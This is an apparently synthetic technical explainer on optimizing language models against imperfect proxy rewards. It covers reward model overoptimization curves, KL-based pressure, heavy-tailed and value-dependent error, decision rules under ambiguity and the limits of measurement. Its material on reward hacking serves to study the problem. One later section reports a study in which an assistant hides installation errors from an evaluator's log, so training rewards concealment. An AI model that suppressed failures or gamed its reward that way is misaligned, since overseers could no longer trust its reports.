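# How hard to optimize an imperfect objective when its error distribution is ambiguous

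## The decision: how hard to push on an imperfect measure

In machine learning, a proxy objective is a measurable score that developers optimize because what they actually want is impractical or impossible to measure. For example, nobody can check by hand whether every answer from a language model is helpful and accurate, so developers collect a limited number of human judgements, train a second model (a reward model) to predict them, and optimize the language model against the predictions. OpenAI presents its own use of this method as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Some optimization against a proxy usually helps, but past a certain point more can do harm even while the proxy score keeps rising, so the developer has to decide how much to apply.

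### True value, proxy and error

The true value V is what the developer wants from an output, and the proxy U is the score that stands in for V. The error is X = U − V, so an output with a large positive error looks better than it is.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example in which a language model answers the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 attempts, the proxy ranked "A sponge" highest, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a true score of 0.48. Out of 100 attempts, the top-ranked answer was a muddled sentence about a tornado full of debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a true score of −0.34. The error of the top-ranked answer rose from about −0.25 to 1.23. Results for single questions are erratic (out of 30,000 attempts, the top-ranked answer was a passable one about potholes), and regular patterns appear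 only in averages over many questions.

The reference policy is the model, or the distribution of its outputs, before any optimization against the proxy. Optimization pressure is how far optimization has moved the model's behaviour from that starting point. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over outputs drawn from the optimized policy π, where π_ref is the reference policy. The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat. If a developer draws outputs from the reference policy until one lands in an acceptable subset, the KL divergence is minus the log of that subset's probability. Accepting only the top 1% of outputs therefore gives a divergence of log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

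### Three dials

The simplest way to control optimization pressure is to choose n in best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is log n − (n−1)/n. The formula follows from ranking all outputs by proxy score on a scale u from 0 to 1. A single draw is uniform on that scale, and the best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density, which is log n + (n−1)·E[log u], and E[log u] is −1/n. The divergence is 0.64 nats for best-of-4, 5.9 for best-of-1,000 and 10.0 for best-of-60,000. Because it grows logarithmically with n, strong optimization pressure soon requires a very large number of samples.

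Much of the literature treated the formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. It is accurate when the model is unlikely to produce the same output twice among the n draws, which is typical of long text. For short answers, it greatly overestimates the divergence. With two equally likely outputs, for example, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, however large n becomes.

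The developer can also set the optimization pressure through the weight λ on a KL penalty, training the model to maximize average U minus λ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. The ideal solution multiplies the reference probability of each output by exp(U/λ) and rescales, so a smaller λ means more pressure. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) note in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that this problem is equivalent to maximizing the proxy under a fixed KL budget, so varying λ traces the same curve as varying the budget.

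The third choice is when to stop training. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly as the square of the number of training steps. At a given KL divergence, the true score was about the same whether they added a penalty or stopped training early. They warned that this result may depend on the training settings.

### The measured curve

Measuring how true value responds to optimization pressure takes many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They treated its score as the true value and called it the "gold" reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. The researchers held back some of these labels for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then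 optimized a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score as the pressure increased. Gold scores were scaled so that the reference policy averaged zero and one unit was one standard deviation.

With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the average gold score:

- for best-of-n, d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d)

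The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy and the optimization method. In both formulas, α sets the early gain and β sets the later damage. Overoptimization is the range of pressure in which the proxy still rises while true value falls.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that if proxy scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the ideal KL-penalized policy raises the average proxy score by exactly σ√2 times d. Working in d is useful because undisturbed optimization then gives a straight line, and the β term is the departure from that line.

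The best-of-n curve is a parabola. It peaks at pressure d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β), and returns to zero at twice that pressure. One figure caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but it is the value of d at which the score peaks. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Because β is inside the exponential, a modest error in β moves the best stopping point a long way.

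The best-of-n formula held up in a fairly demanding test. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats) and only then ran n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable near the start, where its slope is infinite, and they say it probably does not apply there.

The damage shrank smoothly as proxies got larger. More training data also helped, though less regularly. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to degrade it. The same KL therefore does not represent the same amount of optimization under the two methods, and one method's coefficients cannot be used for the other.

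### What later work confirmed and changed

The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied three methods that train a model directly on preference pairs, and scored the results by how often GPT-4 preferred them to human-written summaries. Win rates rose and then fell for all three methods, although one showed little or no decline at the largest model size. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in d, which is the best-of-n shape, fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than any particular equation for it.

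It has become clearer since 2022 how the peak moves with data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly like the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, though plain log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. In their theoretical model, the right KL budget grows like log M, so 500 times as much data raises it by only about 6 nats.

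Fresh data also helps. Gao and colleagues predicted that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model each time, would add βd·log k to the final score. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi ran four such rounds on small models in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). Overoptimization tended to shrink from round to round, with diminishing gains after the third, but a little remained in every variant they tried.

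Best-of-n is still considered efficient. Monteiro Paes and colleagues computed the highest reward attainable at each KL divergence and found that best-of-n came close to that limit, while three common training algorithms fell well short.

Most of this evidence uses a model in place of the human. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) uses real human ratings and derives a gain of A·d + B·d² near the reference policy. This is the same form as for best-of-n, with A for α and B for −β. Estimates from one set of rated items predicted the gain on others better than simpler baselines did. But the paper tests these predictions only up to 0.10 nats, less pressure than best-of-2 applies, so the result is little help in locating a peak.

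A hump is not guaranteed either. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four possibilities as pressure rises: true value improves throughout, rises and then falls, falls and then rises, or falls from the outset. The paper's theorem that best-of-n can produce at most one turning point for any bounded true reward is too broad as stated. For example, if average true value at proxy rank u is u − u³⁰ + u¹⁰⁰⁰, it rises, falls and rises again as u increases. The expected true value of best-of-n is then about 0.47 at n = 1, 0.70 at n = 5 and 0.29 at n = 200, and it approaches 1 as n grows further. The theorem's conclusion does hold when average true value changes direction at most once along the proxy's ranking, which is a reasonable working assumption.

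Early decline does seem to happen in practice. *Better Call Reward* (2026) documents a training run on legal reasoning in which accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 0.50 to 0.44 to 0.33 over the first three checkpoints, while the proxy reward rose and the logged KL stayed under 0.01. The sample is small, but accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had dropped by 0.43 by the end of training. Neither of Gao and colleagues' formulas can describe such a curve if α is positive.

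### Risk and ambiguity

Gao and colleagues could fit β because they had the gold score. A developer working with real people can observe the true score only partly, at best. In a forum discussion of the paper, its first author, posting as leogao, separated three gaps: the reward model is less valid on outputs unlike its training data, it captures that data imperfectly, and the data may not reflect what people want, for example when an answer only looks good to the rater. The gold-model design leaves out the third gap, which leogao thought could plausibly account for most of the difficulty. A β fitted against a gold model, or against human ratings, may therefore be too optimistic by an unknown amount.

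An error model is a probability distribution for the error X, including how the error depends on true value. If the developer knows the right error model, the outcome of any one draw is still uncertain, but the developer can compute the average result at every pressure and pick the pressure with the best average. Decision theorists call this risk. If several error models remain plausible and nothing justifies assigning them particular probabilities, the developer faces ambiguity, and those models form the ambiguity set.

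Daniel Ellsberg's urn, from 1961, shows that people treat the two differently. The urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Offered a prize for drawing red or the same prize for drawing black, many people choose red. Offered a prize for "red or yellow" or for "black or yellow", many of the same people choose "black or yellow". The first choice makes sense only if red is likelier than black, the second only if black is likelier than red. No single probability for the colours supports both. What the two preferred bets share is a known chance of winning (30 in 90 and 60 in 90). Whether this is a mistake or a sensible response to missing information is still in dispute, and the rules for choosing pressure divide along similar lines:

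- Bayesian: put a probability on each error model and choose the pressure with the highest average true value.
- Worst-case, or maximin: choose the pressure whose lowest true value over the ambiguity set is highest.
- Minimax regret: choose the pressure whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the true value missed compared with the best pressure for the error model that turns out to hold.
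- Ambiguity-averse: choose by a compromise between the average and the worst case, leaning further towards the worst case the less one trusts any single set of probabilities.

### A running example

We can compare these rules using a small example with invented numbers. It uses the best-of-n form, so the gain in true value over the reference policy is G(d) = αd − βd². The developer knows that α = 1. For a sense of scale, if true value is measured in standard deviations, Choi and colleagues' formula for A gives 1 when proxy and true value have a correlation of about 0.71 under the reference policy. The comparison is rough because that formula is for the KL-penalty path.

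The developer does not know whether β is 0.2, meaning the proxy holds up well under optimization pressure, or 0.8, meaning it is fragile. The ambiguity set contains only these two values.

If β is 0.2, the ideal pressure is d = 2.5, or n of about 1,400, and the gain is 1.25. If β is 0.8, the ideal pressure is d = 0.625, or n of about 3, and the gain is 0.3125.

| n | KL (nats) | d | Gain if β = 0.2 | Gain if β = 0.8 |
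|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| 12 | 1.57 | 1.25 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 | −0.99 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 | −2.50 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 | −4.84 |

If the proxy is fragile, best-of-12 is already no better than taking the first output, but if it is sturdy, going from n = 12 to n = 1,400 adds another 0.31. The developer has to choose d without knowing β, and the two possible mistakes differ in size. A developer who wrongly assumes the proxy is sturdy ends up 2.5 below the reference policy, while one who wrongly assumes it is fragile still gains about 0.55 of the available 1.25.

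## How the shape of the error determines what more pressure yields

In the running example, β measures how far the gain in true value falls short of a straight line as pressure increases. The source of that shortfall depends on how true value and error are distributed under the reference policy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derived an exact formula for this under a KL penalty.

### The covariance formula

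As explained earlier, the ideal policy under this penalty multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(U/λ) and rescales. The overall weight on an output is therefore

w = exp(U/λ) / E[exp(U/λ)]

where E is the average under the reference policy. The gain in average true value is then Cov(V, w), the covariance between true value and this weight, also under the reference policy.

The denominator makes the weights average 1, and a weight of 3 makes an output three times as likely. The covariance is positive if outputs with above-average true value tend to get above-average weight. The new average of V is E[V·w]. Since E[w] = 1, subtracting the old average gives E[V·w] − E[V]·E[w], which is the covariance of V and w. Since U = V + X, the error X affects the result only through the weight.

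Here is an invented case with three possible answers:

| Answer | Reference probability | V | U | Weight, λ = 2 | Weight, λ = 1 | Weight, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasive | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Good | 0.49 | 1 | 1 | 1.22 | 1.34 | 0.91 |
| Flattering but wrong | 0.01 | −2 | 3 | 3.3 | 9.9 | 49 |
| **Gain in average V** | | | | **0.06** | **−0.01** | **−1.02** |

At λ = 2, the wrong answer is still rare, and the shift from evasive to good answers outweighs its harm. At λ = 0.5, the wrong answer has half the probability, and even the good answer is less likely than it was before optimization.

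Differentiating the formula with respect to 1/λ shows that average true value changes at a rate equal to the covariance between V and U under the current, partly optimized policy. Average true value therefore rises at first if V and U are positively correlated under the reference policy, and it peaks when their correlation under the current policy falls to zero.

### Normal errors give a straight line

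If V and U are jointly normal, exponential weighting shifts their distribution without changing its shape, so their covariance is the same at every pressure. The gain is Cov(V, U)/λ. In terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence, the gain is √2·ρ·σ·d, where ρ is the correlation between V and U and σ is the standard deviation of V. In the running example with β = 0, V and X are independent with variance 1, so ρ = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 and the gain is exactly d.

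The line also slopes downwards when Cov(V, U) = Var(V) + Cov(V, X) is negative, which happens if error is high enough where true value is low. For example, if V has variance 1, X has variance 4 and their correlation is −0.75, the gain is −0.5d. But under joint normality, the gain never rises and then falls.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, reached a similar conclusion for a developer who keeps only outputs with a proxy score above a threshold m. If V has variance a, X has variance b and their covariance is c, the average true value among the kept outputs approaches m·(a + c)/(a + b + 2c) as m increases. They assume that a is larger than b, which guarantees a positive slope. Among the kept outputs, the correlation between proxy and true value shrinks towards zero, but average true value grows without limit. They call this the benign form of Goodhart's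 law.

They also conclude that positive covariance between V and X reduces the true value obtained, which holds for a fixed threshold but usually not for a fixed amount of optimization pressure. Positive covariance makes high proxy scores more common, so the same threshold is less selective. The gain per unit of d is √2·(a + c)/√(a + b + 2c), which increases with c as long as c is greater than −b.

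### Heavy-tailed error and the KL penalty

The covariance formula requires E[exp(U/λ)] to be finite. If the proxy score has a heavy upper tail, that average is infinite for every λ, and no ideal policy exists. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that some policies then reach an arbitrarily high average proxy score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

Their proof constructs such policies. If q is the reference probability that the score exceeds a large value t, the constructed policy raises that probability to c/t, for some constant c. This raises the average score by about c or more, because the added probability lies on scores above t. The KL divergence from the reference is at most about (c/t)·log(1/q). With a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases. With an exponential tail the divergence levels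 off, and with a normal tail it grows.

Suppose the error exceeds t with probability t⁻³, for t above 1, and is independent of true value. The policy raises this probability to t^(−0.8), the rate Kwa and colleagues use in their illustration. The last column gives the smallest KL divergence needed for the same gain if the error were normal with the same standard deviation (0.87).

| t | Chance of exceeding t, before → after | Gain in average proxy score | KL, power-law error (nats) | KL, normal error (nats) |
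|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁻³ → 0.16 | 2.1 | 0.66 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ → 0.004 | 6.0 | 0.057 | 24 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ → 0.0001 | 15 | 0.0024 | 150 |

The gain in true value is zero in every row because the policy changes only how often large errors occur. The construction also works for language models, which can in principle produce any distribution over complete answers.

If V is light-tailed, true value could not have risen much at low KL divergence, even with a different relationship between V and X. For any s > 0, a standard inequality limits average true value under the new policy to (KL + log E[exp(sV)])/s. As the KL divergence approaches zero, a suitably small s brings this limit down to the reference average. If the lower tail of V is also light, the same argument applied to −V shows that true value cannot fall much either. At very low KL, then, the new policy has an enormous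 proxy score but roughly the same true value as the reference policy.

These results show only that such policies exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that whether it does depends on the training dynamics, but they consider it likely when developers hold KL at a fixed level. They argue that once rare, extreme errors supply most of the proxy score, the policy can raise the score further by making those errors more extreme, and can offset the added KL by giving up quality elsewhere.

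One remedy is a divergence that penalizes large weights more severely than KL does. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies Rényi divergence, a family that includes KL as a limiting case. The order-2 version is the log of the average squared weight. For the last row of the table it is 16 nats, while KL is 0.0024. The paper proves that a Rényi budget keeps the average proxy score finite when the chance of exceeding t falls at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), up to scaling, for some θ > 0. This condition covers many heavy-tailed errors, but not power laws.

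Best-of-n has a built-in limit of this kind because it can make any output at most n times as likely. The policy in the last row makes the extreme outputs 100 billion times as likely. Under the same tail condition, Zhang and colleagues show that the average proxy score from best-of-n grows no faster than about (log n)^(1/θ). But a limit on the proxy score does not by itself ensure that true value rises.

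Capping the proxy score also rules out the extreme policies. Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap can introduce new errors. For example, a trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid very large losses. Rescaling the proxy without changing the order of its scores has no effect on best-of-n, which uses only the order.

### Light-tailed, independent error

Optimizing harder works much better if the error is independent of true value and has thin tails. The weight exp(U/λ) then splits into exp(V/λ)·exp(X/λ), and the error factor cancels in the covariance formula. At any λ, average true value is the same as if the developer had optimized V directly. Kwa and colleagues prove that this average grows without limit as λ approaches zero, provided V has no upper bound. Their definition of light-tailed includes exponential tails, for which E[exp(X/λ)] becomes infinite once λ is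 small enough. The cancellation argument therefore needs tails thinner than any exponential, such as normal ones.

Selecting for the error still uses up part of the KL divergence, and that part is half when V and X are independent normals with equal variance. Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude from another of their formulas that the loss from using a proxy grows exponentially with the error and with 1/λ. It can, but under independence and thin tails the loss at a given λ is zero, however large the error.

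### A numerical comparison

Kwa and colleagues proved similar results for keeping only outputs above a proxy threshold, which resembles best-of-n with a large n. If error is independent of true value V and has a heavy, regular tail, and V has a sufficiently thinner tail, then the average V of the kept outputs returns to the reference average as the threshold rises. This happens because a very high proxy score almost always comes from a very large error. The chance of an error large enough to pass the threshold hardly depends on whether V is a little higher or lower, so selection leaves the distribution of V nearly unchanged.

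If the error tail is thin enough, an extra unit of V multiplies the chance of clearing the threshold by a factor that grows without limit as the threshold rises, and average true value grows without limit too.

The table compares two errors that common summary statistics don't distinguish. Both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and are independent of the true value V, which is standard normal, so the proxy's correlation with V is 0.71 in both cases. One error is normal, and the other follows a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has power-law tails.

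| Share of outputs kept | KL (nats) | Average V, normal error | Average V, power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 1.5 | 0.96 | 1.06 |
| 6.3% | 2.8 | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| 3.1% | 3.5 | 1.59 | 1.40 |
| 1.6% | 4.2 | 1.77 | 1.33 |
| 0.11% | 6.8 | 2.4 | 0.56 |
| 0.022% | 8.4 | 2.7 | 0.31 |

Under mild selection, the power-law error gives slightly better results because most of its values are small. Results are best when about the top 3% is kept, and most of the gain is gone when only the top 0.022% is kept. A developer who had tested only down to the top 6% would have seen almost no difference between the two error distributions.

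If the true value V is standard normal and independent of the error, the average true value of outputs with proxy scores above u equals the density of the proxy score at u divided by the probability of exceeding u. As u increases, this average keeps rising for normal error, levels off for exponential error, and falls toward zero for power-law error.

### Weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found the same pattern when true value is spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponential error, true value rises to a plateau, so further optimization neither helps nor hurts. They call this the weak form of Goodhart's law. With power-law error, true value rises and then falls back to the average it would have without selection. They call this the strong form, because proxy and true value become negatively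 correlated among the top-scoring outputs.

If true value and error both have power-law tails, the outcome depends on which tail is thicker. When true value has the thicker tail, the correlation between the proxy and true value among top outputs approaches 1, and the proxy becomes an excellent guide. When error has the thicker tail, that correlation turns negative, though this may happen only under very strong selection. In one example, it happens only at about the top 1 in 4 million outputs.

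As a rule of thumb, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest keeping a share of at least √(ρ⁻² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between proxy and true value. A correlation of 0.9 would mean keeping at least the top 49%, and safely keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule comes from the case where true value is bounded and error follows a power law, and it does not carry over well to other cases. At the correlation of 0.71 in the table above, the rule would allow no selection at all, yet keeping the top 3% raises true value by 1.4 standard deviations even with power-law error.

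They also report results for log-normal error, which they could analyse only numerically. Average true value appeared to rise, fall and rise again, but they caution that the computation may be unreliable. If the second rise is real, it cannot last. Log-normal error meets the conditions of Kwa and colleagues' theorem, so average true value must eventually return to the reference average.

### When error depends on true value

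If the error is independent of true value, no method that favours higher proxy scores can reduce average true value below the reference policy's average. For any given error, an output with higher true value has a higher proxy score and so gets at least as much weight, which means the covariance between true value V and the weight cannot be negative. Heavy-tailed error can still eliminate the whole gain from optimization, even when it is independent of true value.

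Dependence between the error and true value can stop true value from growing without limit under stronger selection, even when the error has thin tails and averages zero at every level of true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value V is standard normal, the error is normal with standard deviation 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and there is no error otherwise. Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from the noisy band. The paper says average true value approaches 0, but it approaches 1, because outputs at the top of the band need the smallest error to clear the threshold. The example still supports their point, since the limit is finite. If we move the noisy band to between −3 and −2, mild selection still raises average true value, but strong selection drives it to −2.

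Kwa and colleagues think dependence between error and true quality explains the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, since the reward models Kwa's group examined appeared to be light-tailed. Pushing a policy toward high error may also push it toward features that are bad in themselves. For instance, a long, confident answer full of invented references may be both overrated and worse than average.

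Optimizing harder can do unlimited harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of true value, but a thicker tail where true value is lower. As selection becomes stricter, the average true value of what is selected falls towards minus infinity. A developer who checked the proxy only for bias and uneven variance would miss the problem.

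In Majka and El-Mhamdi's dependent example, true value is never negative and averages 1, and large errors occur mostly where true value is close to zero. Under strong selection, the average true value of the outputs kept is roughly equal to the share kept, whatever the thickness of the error tail, so it falls to zero as selection strengthens. At equal pressure, the tail therefore makes no difference, and the loss comes entirely from the dependence between error and true value. They also found that average true value falls faster as the threshold rises when the tail is thinner. This seems to reverse the usual lesson about tails, but it happens because a given threshold keeps a smaller share of outputs when the tail is thinner.

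### How many turning points?

Khalaf and colleagues' theorem that true value has at most one turning point covers best-of-n and other methods in which raising the pressure consistently shifts probability towards higher proxy scores. Specifically, for any two pressures, the ratio of the density at the higher pressure to the density at the lower one must increase with the score. KL-penalized training also meets this condition.

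The theorem holds only if average true value changes direction at most once along the proxy's ranking. The published proof uses a result about how often a weighted average of a fixed function can change sign, but applies it to a function that changes with pressure. We can repair the argument by using average true value at each rank, minus any constant, as the fixed function. If average true value has one turning point, this function crosses zero at most twice. For best-of-n and the KL penalty, expected true value minus the same constant then also crosses zero at most twice as pressure rises, so expected true value cannot change direction more than once.

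The direction at the start and the direction under strong pressure then alone determine which of the four patterns described earlier occurs. For best-of-n, the direction under strong pressure depends on whether average true value is rising or falling at the very top of the proxy's ranking. Khalaf and colleagues read the initial direction from the bottom of the ranking, but this works only if n can start near zero. Real best-of-n starts at n = 1, where all ranks count equally, and the initial direction is given by the sign of the covariance between true value and the logarithm of the rank. For example, if average true value peaks at the 10th percentile of the ranking and declines from there, it is rising at the bottom, yet going from one sample to two lowers the average true value of the selected output.

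If true value has only one turning point as pressure increases, a developer who can measure it can search for the peak by checking whether a little more pressure still helps. Khalaf and colleagues' tuning algorithm, HedgeTune, relies on this. If there are several turning points, the search could stop at a peak that isn't the highest.

### What an error model has to specify

Strictly speaking, real proxy scores have no heavy tails, because a model with limited context can produce only finitely many outputs and its scores are therefore bounded. Kwa and colleagues treat a score as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over that range. Other papers use the term differently. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) scale proxy scores to lie between 0 and 1, and call the tail heavy when many outputs score close to the maximum.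 They conclude that light tails favour best-of-n and heavy tails favour more cautious selection. Despite the similar wording, this is a different finding, because their tail belongs to the proxy score rather than the error and their conclusion comes from comparing upper bounds on regret.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) draw a much broader conclusion from the tail results. They argue that developers of general-purpose AI cannot locate the turning point in advance, that the strong form of Goodhart's law is plausibly the default, and that optimization therefore needs a principled limit. The numerical comparison above gives the first claim some support, since mild selection barely distinguished a harmless error from one that eventually wiped out the gain. The second claim is harder to justify because the theorems show what follows from each kind of error, but not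 which kind is common.

The features of an error model that matter most for choosing how much pressure to apply are how heavy its tail is and how the error depends on true value. The error's overall variance and its correlation with true value mostly determine the early gain, α in the running example, while the tail and the dependence determine β. If the proxy in that example is fragile, the developer can end up 2.5 below the reference policy, a loss that independent error could not produce. A developer with good reason to believe that the error is independent of true value would risk only wasted effort by optimizing too hard, even without knowing anything about the tail.

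## What measurement can and cannot reveal about the error

A developer can test a proxy by drawing outputs from the reference policy, scoring them, and asking people to judge their true value. This shows typical errors well, but it reveals much less about the tail of the error distribution and how the error depends on true value. Those two properties determine the outcome under strong optimization pressure.

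### How far a sample reaches

Best-of-n mostly selects outputs from about the top 1/n of the proxy's ranking. If a developer labels M random outputs for a prompt, on average only one comes from the top 1/M, and there is a 37% chance that none does.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) bounds the effect of a defect in this unseen region. If two error models agree except on the top share δ of the ranking, their predictions for best-of-n differ by at most the full range of true value times 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ, the chance that at least one of n draws lands in that top share. The defect therefore hardly matters while n is far below 1/δ, but it can determine the result once n is far above 1/δ.

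The developer can estimate the result of best-of-n from the labelled sample by weighting an output at rank u by n·uⁿ⁻¹. For large n, this weighting reduces the effective sample size from M to about 2M/n. The standard errors below assume that true value has a standard deviation of 1 among outputs of similar rank.

| n, if M = 1,000 | n, if M = 100,000 | Chance that the winner is from the top 1/M | Labels that effectively count | Standard error |
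|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1% | about 200 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10% | 20 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 63% | 2 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | less than 1 | no usable estimate |

With 1,000 labels, the estimate is tolerable up to about n = 100, or 3.6 nats. With 100,000 labels, the limit rises to about n = 10,000, or 8.2 nats, so 100 times as many labels extend the range by only 4.6 nats. Labelling more prompts makes the average less noisy but doesn't extend the range. For example, a thousand prompts with 32 responses each provide no direct evidence about best-of-100.

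The developer needs fewer labels if they label only the top-scoring output from each batch. To test best-of-10,000, they could draw 10,000 outputs, label the one with the highest score, and repeat this 100 times. This takes 100 labels and gives a standard error of about 0.1, but it requires a million outputs.

No sample is large enough to show that true value will keep rising in larger samples. Gui and colleagues simulated several power-law error distributions, all of which eventually eliminate the gain from selection. With Student t errors of 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, true value peaked and fell before n reached 512. With 30 degrees of freedom, true value was still rising at n = 512, and the curve was indistinguishable from that of a harmless error.

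### Outputs the reference policy never produces

Training can also move a model to outputs that no feasible amount of sampling would find. When Kwa and colleagues searched for token strings that a reward model scores highly, the best one they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the reference language model. Finding it by sampling from that model would take around e¹³⁴⁰ draws.

Labels on the reference policy's outputs don't constrain the error on outputs unlike them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that predicting well on the original distribution doesn't guarantee predicting well on the distribution the optimized policy produces. Many reward models fit the same preference data about equally well, and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that they can assign sharply different scores once the policy moves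 away from that data.

Developers can look for this problem by training several reward models and comparing them. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) describes ten scoring layers trained on top of one frozen language model, each using the same set of about 50,000 preference pairs. The variance of the ten scores for a single response ranged from about 3 to 14. The gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores also varied across layers, so the layers did not differ merely by a constant. The paper also reports training 80 copies of GPT-2 against the average of the ten scores. A larger reward model scored 29% of them below the reference policy.

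Disagreement can grow as training changes the policy. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026), training a pair of policies raised the share of high-disagreement comparisons from 10% to 34%, with the threshold for high disagreement set on the reference policy's outputs. The paper's method searches for adversarial comparisons, so ordinary training may have a smaller effect.

If two reward models on the same scale give different scores, at least one of them is wrong by at least half the difference. Agreement is weaker evidence, because models trained on the same data can make the same mistakes. Banerjee and colleagues' ten layers also share every internal feature of the frozen model, so errors that come from those features could fail to show up as disagreement.

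### Error that varies with true value

Even on ordinary outputs, small differences in how the error spreads among good and bad answers can be hard to measure and still matter a great deal. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers tasks where each answer is either right or wrong and the proxy scores of each group follow a normal distribution. If right answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out, accuracy first rises with n and then falls. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

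n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, and the subscripts c and w stand for correct and wrong. This is a rough scale for the turn and not the exact best n.

Suppose the mean scores of right and wrong answers differ by 1, and the scores of right answers have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, n* is about 7. If it is 1.25, n* is about 3,000, and if it is 1.2, n* is about 270,000. A sample of 300 wrong answers gives a standard error of about 0.05 on their standard deviation, which is too large to tell the last two cases apart.

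Ordinary accuracy figures don't reveal the problem either. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations, the proxy's error varied more among outputs with low true value. The proxy ranked pairs of outputs correctly 83% of the time, but best-of-n performance still declined.

### What evaluators cannot see

The labels have been correct so far, but they can be wrong when evaluators see only part of what an AI system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this case. In its example, an assistant is supposed to install graphics software, and the evaluator reads a log. The assistant can suppress error messages, so a log that doesn't mention the installation could mean either that the assistant never tried it or that it failed and hid the failure. If the evaluator isn't suspicious enough, training on the feedback favours hiding errors.

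Lang and colleagues prove that correcting for what the evaluator sees and believes may not be enough, even with unlimited comparisons and a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs. Feedback reveals only the average value of the possibilities the evaluator considers, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each one is. In the example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. If the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely, true values of 1 and 1 lead to the same feedback as 11 and −9.

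The ambiguity is absent in a second example, where an assistant can choose how much detail to log and the feedback determines true value up to a constant. In four small experiments across the two examples, correcting for the evaluator's limited view led to the best action three times, while the standard method never did. The researchers attribute one of these successes to luck, because the feedback in that experiment was still ambiguous.

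### Measuring the tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested directly whether reward models have heavy tails, using a small model based on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens, and also had Starling score 16,000 shorter texts generated by Llama 7B-chat.

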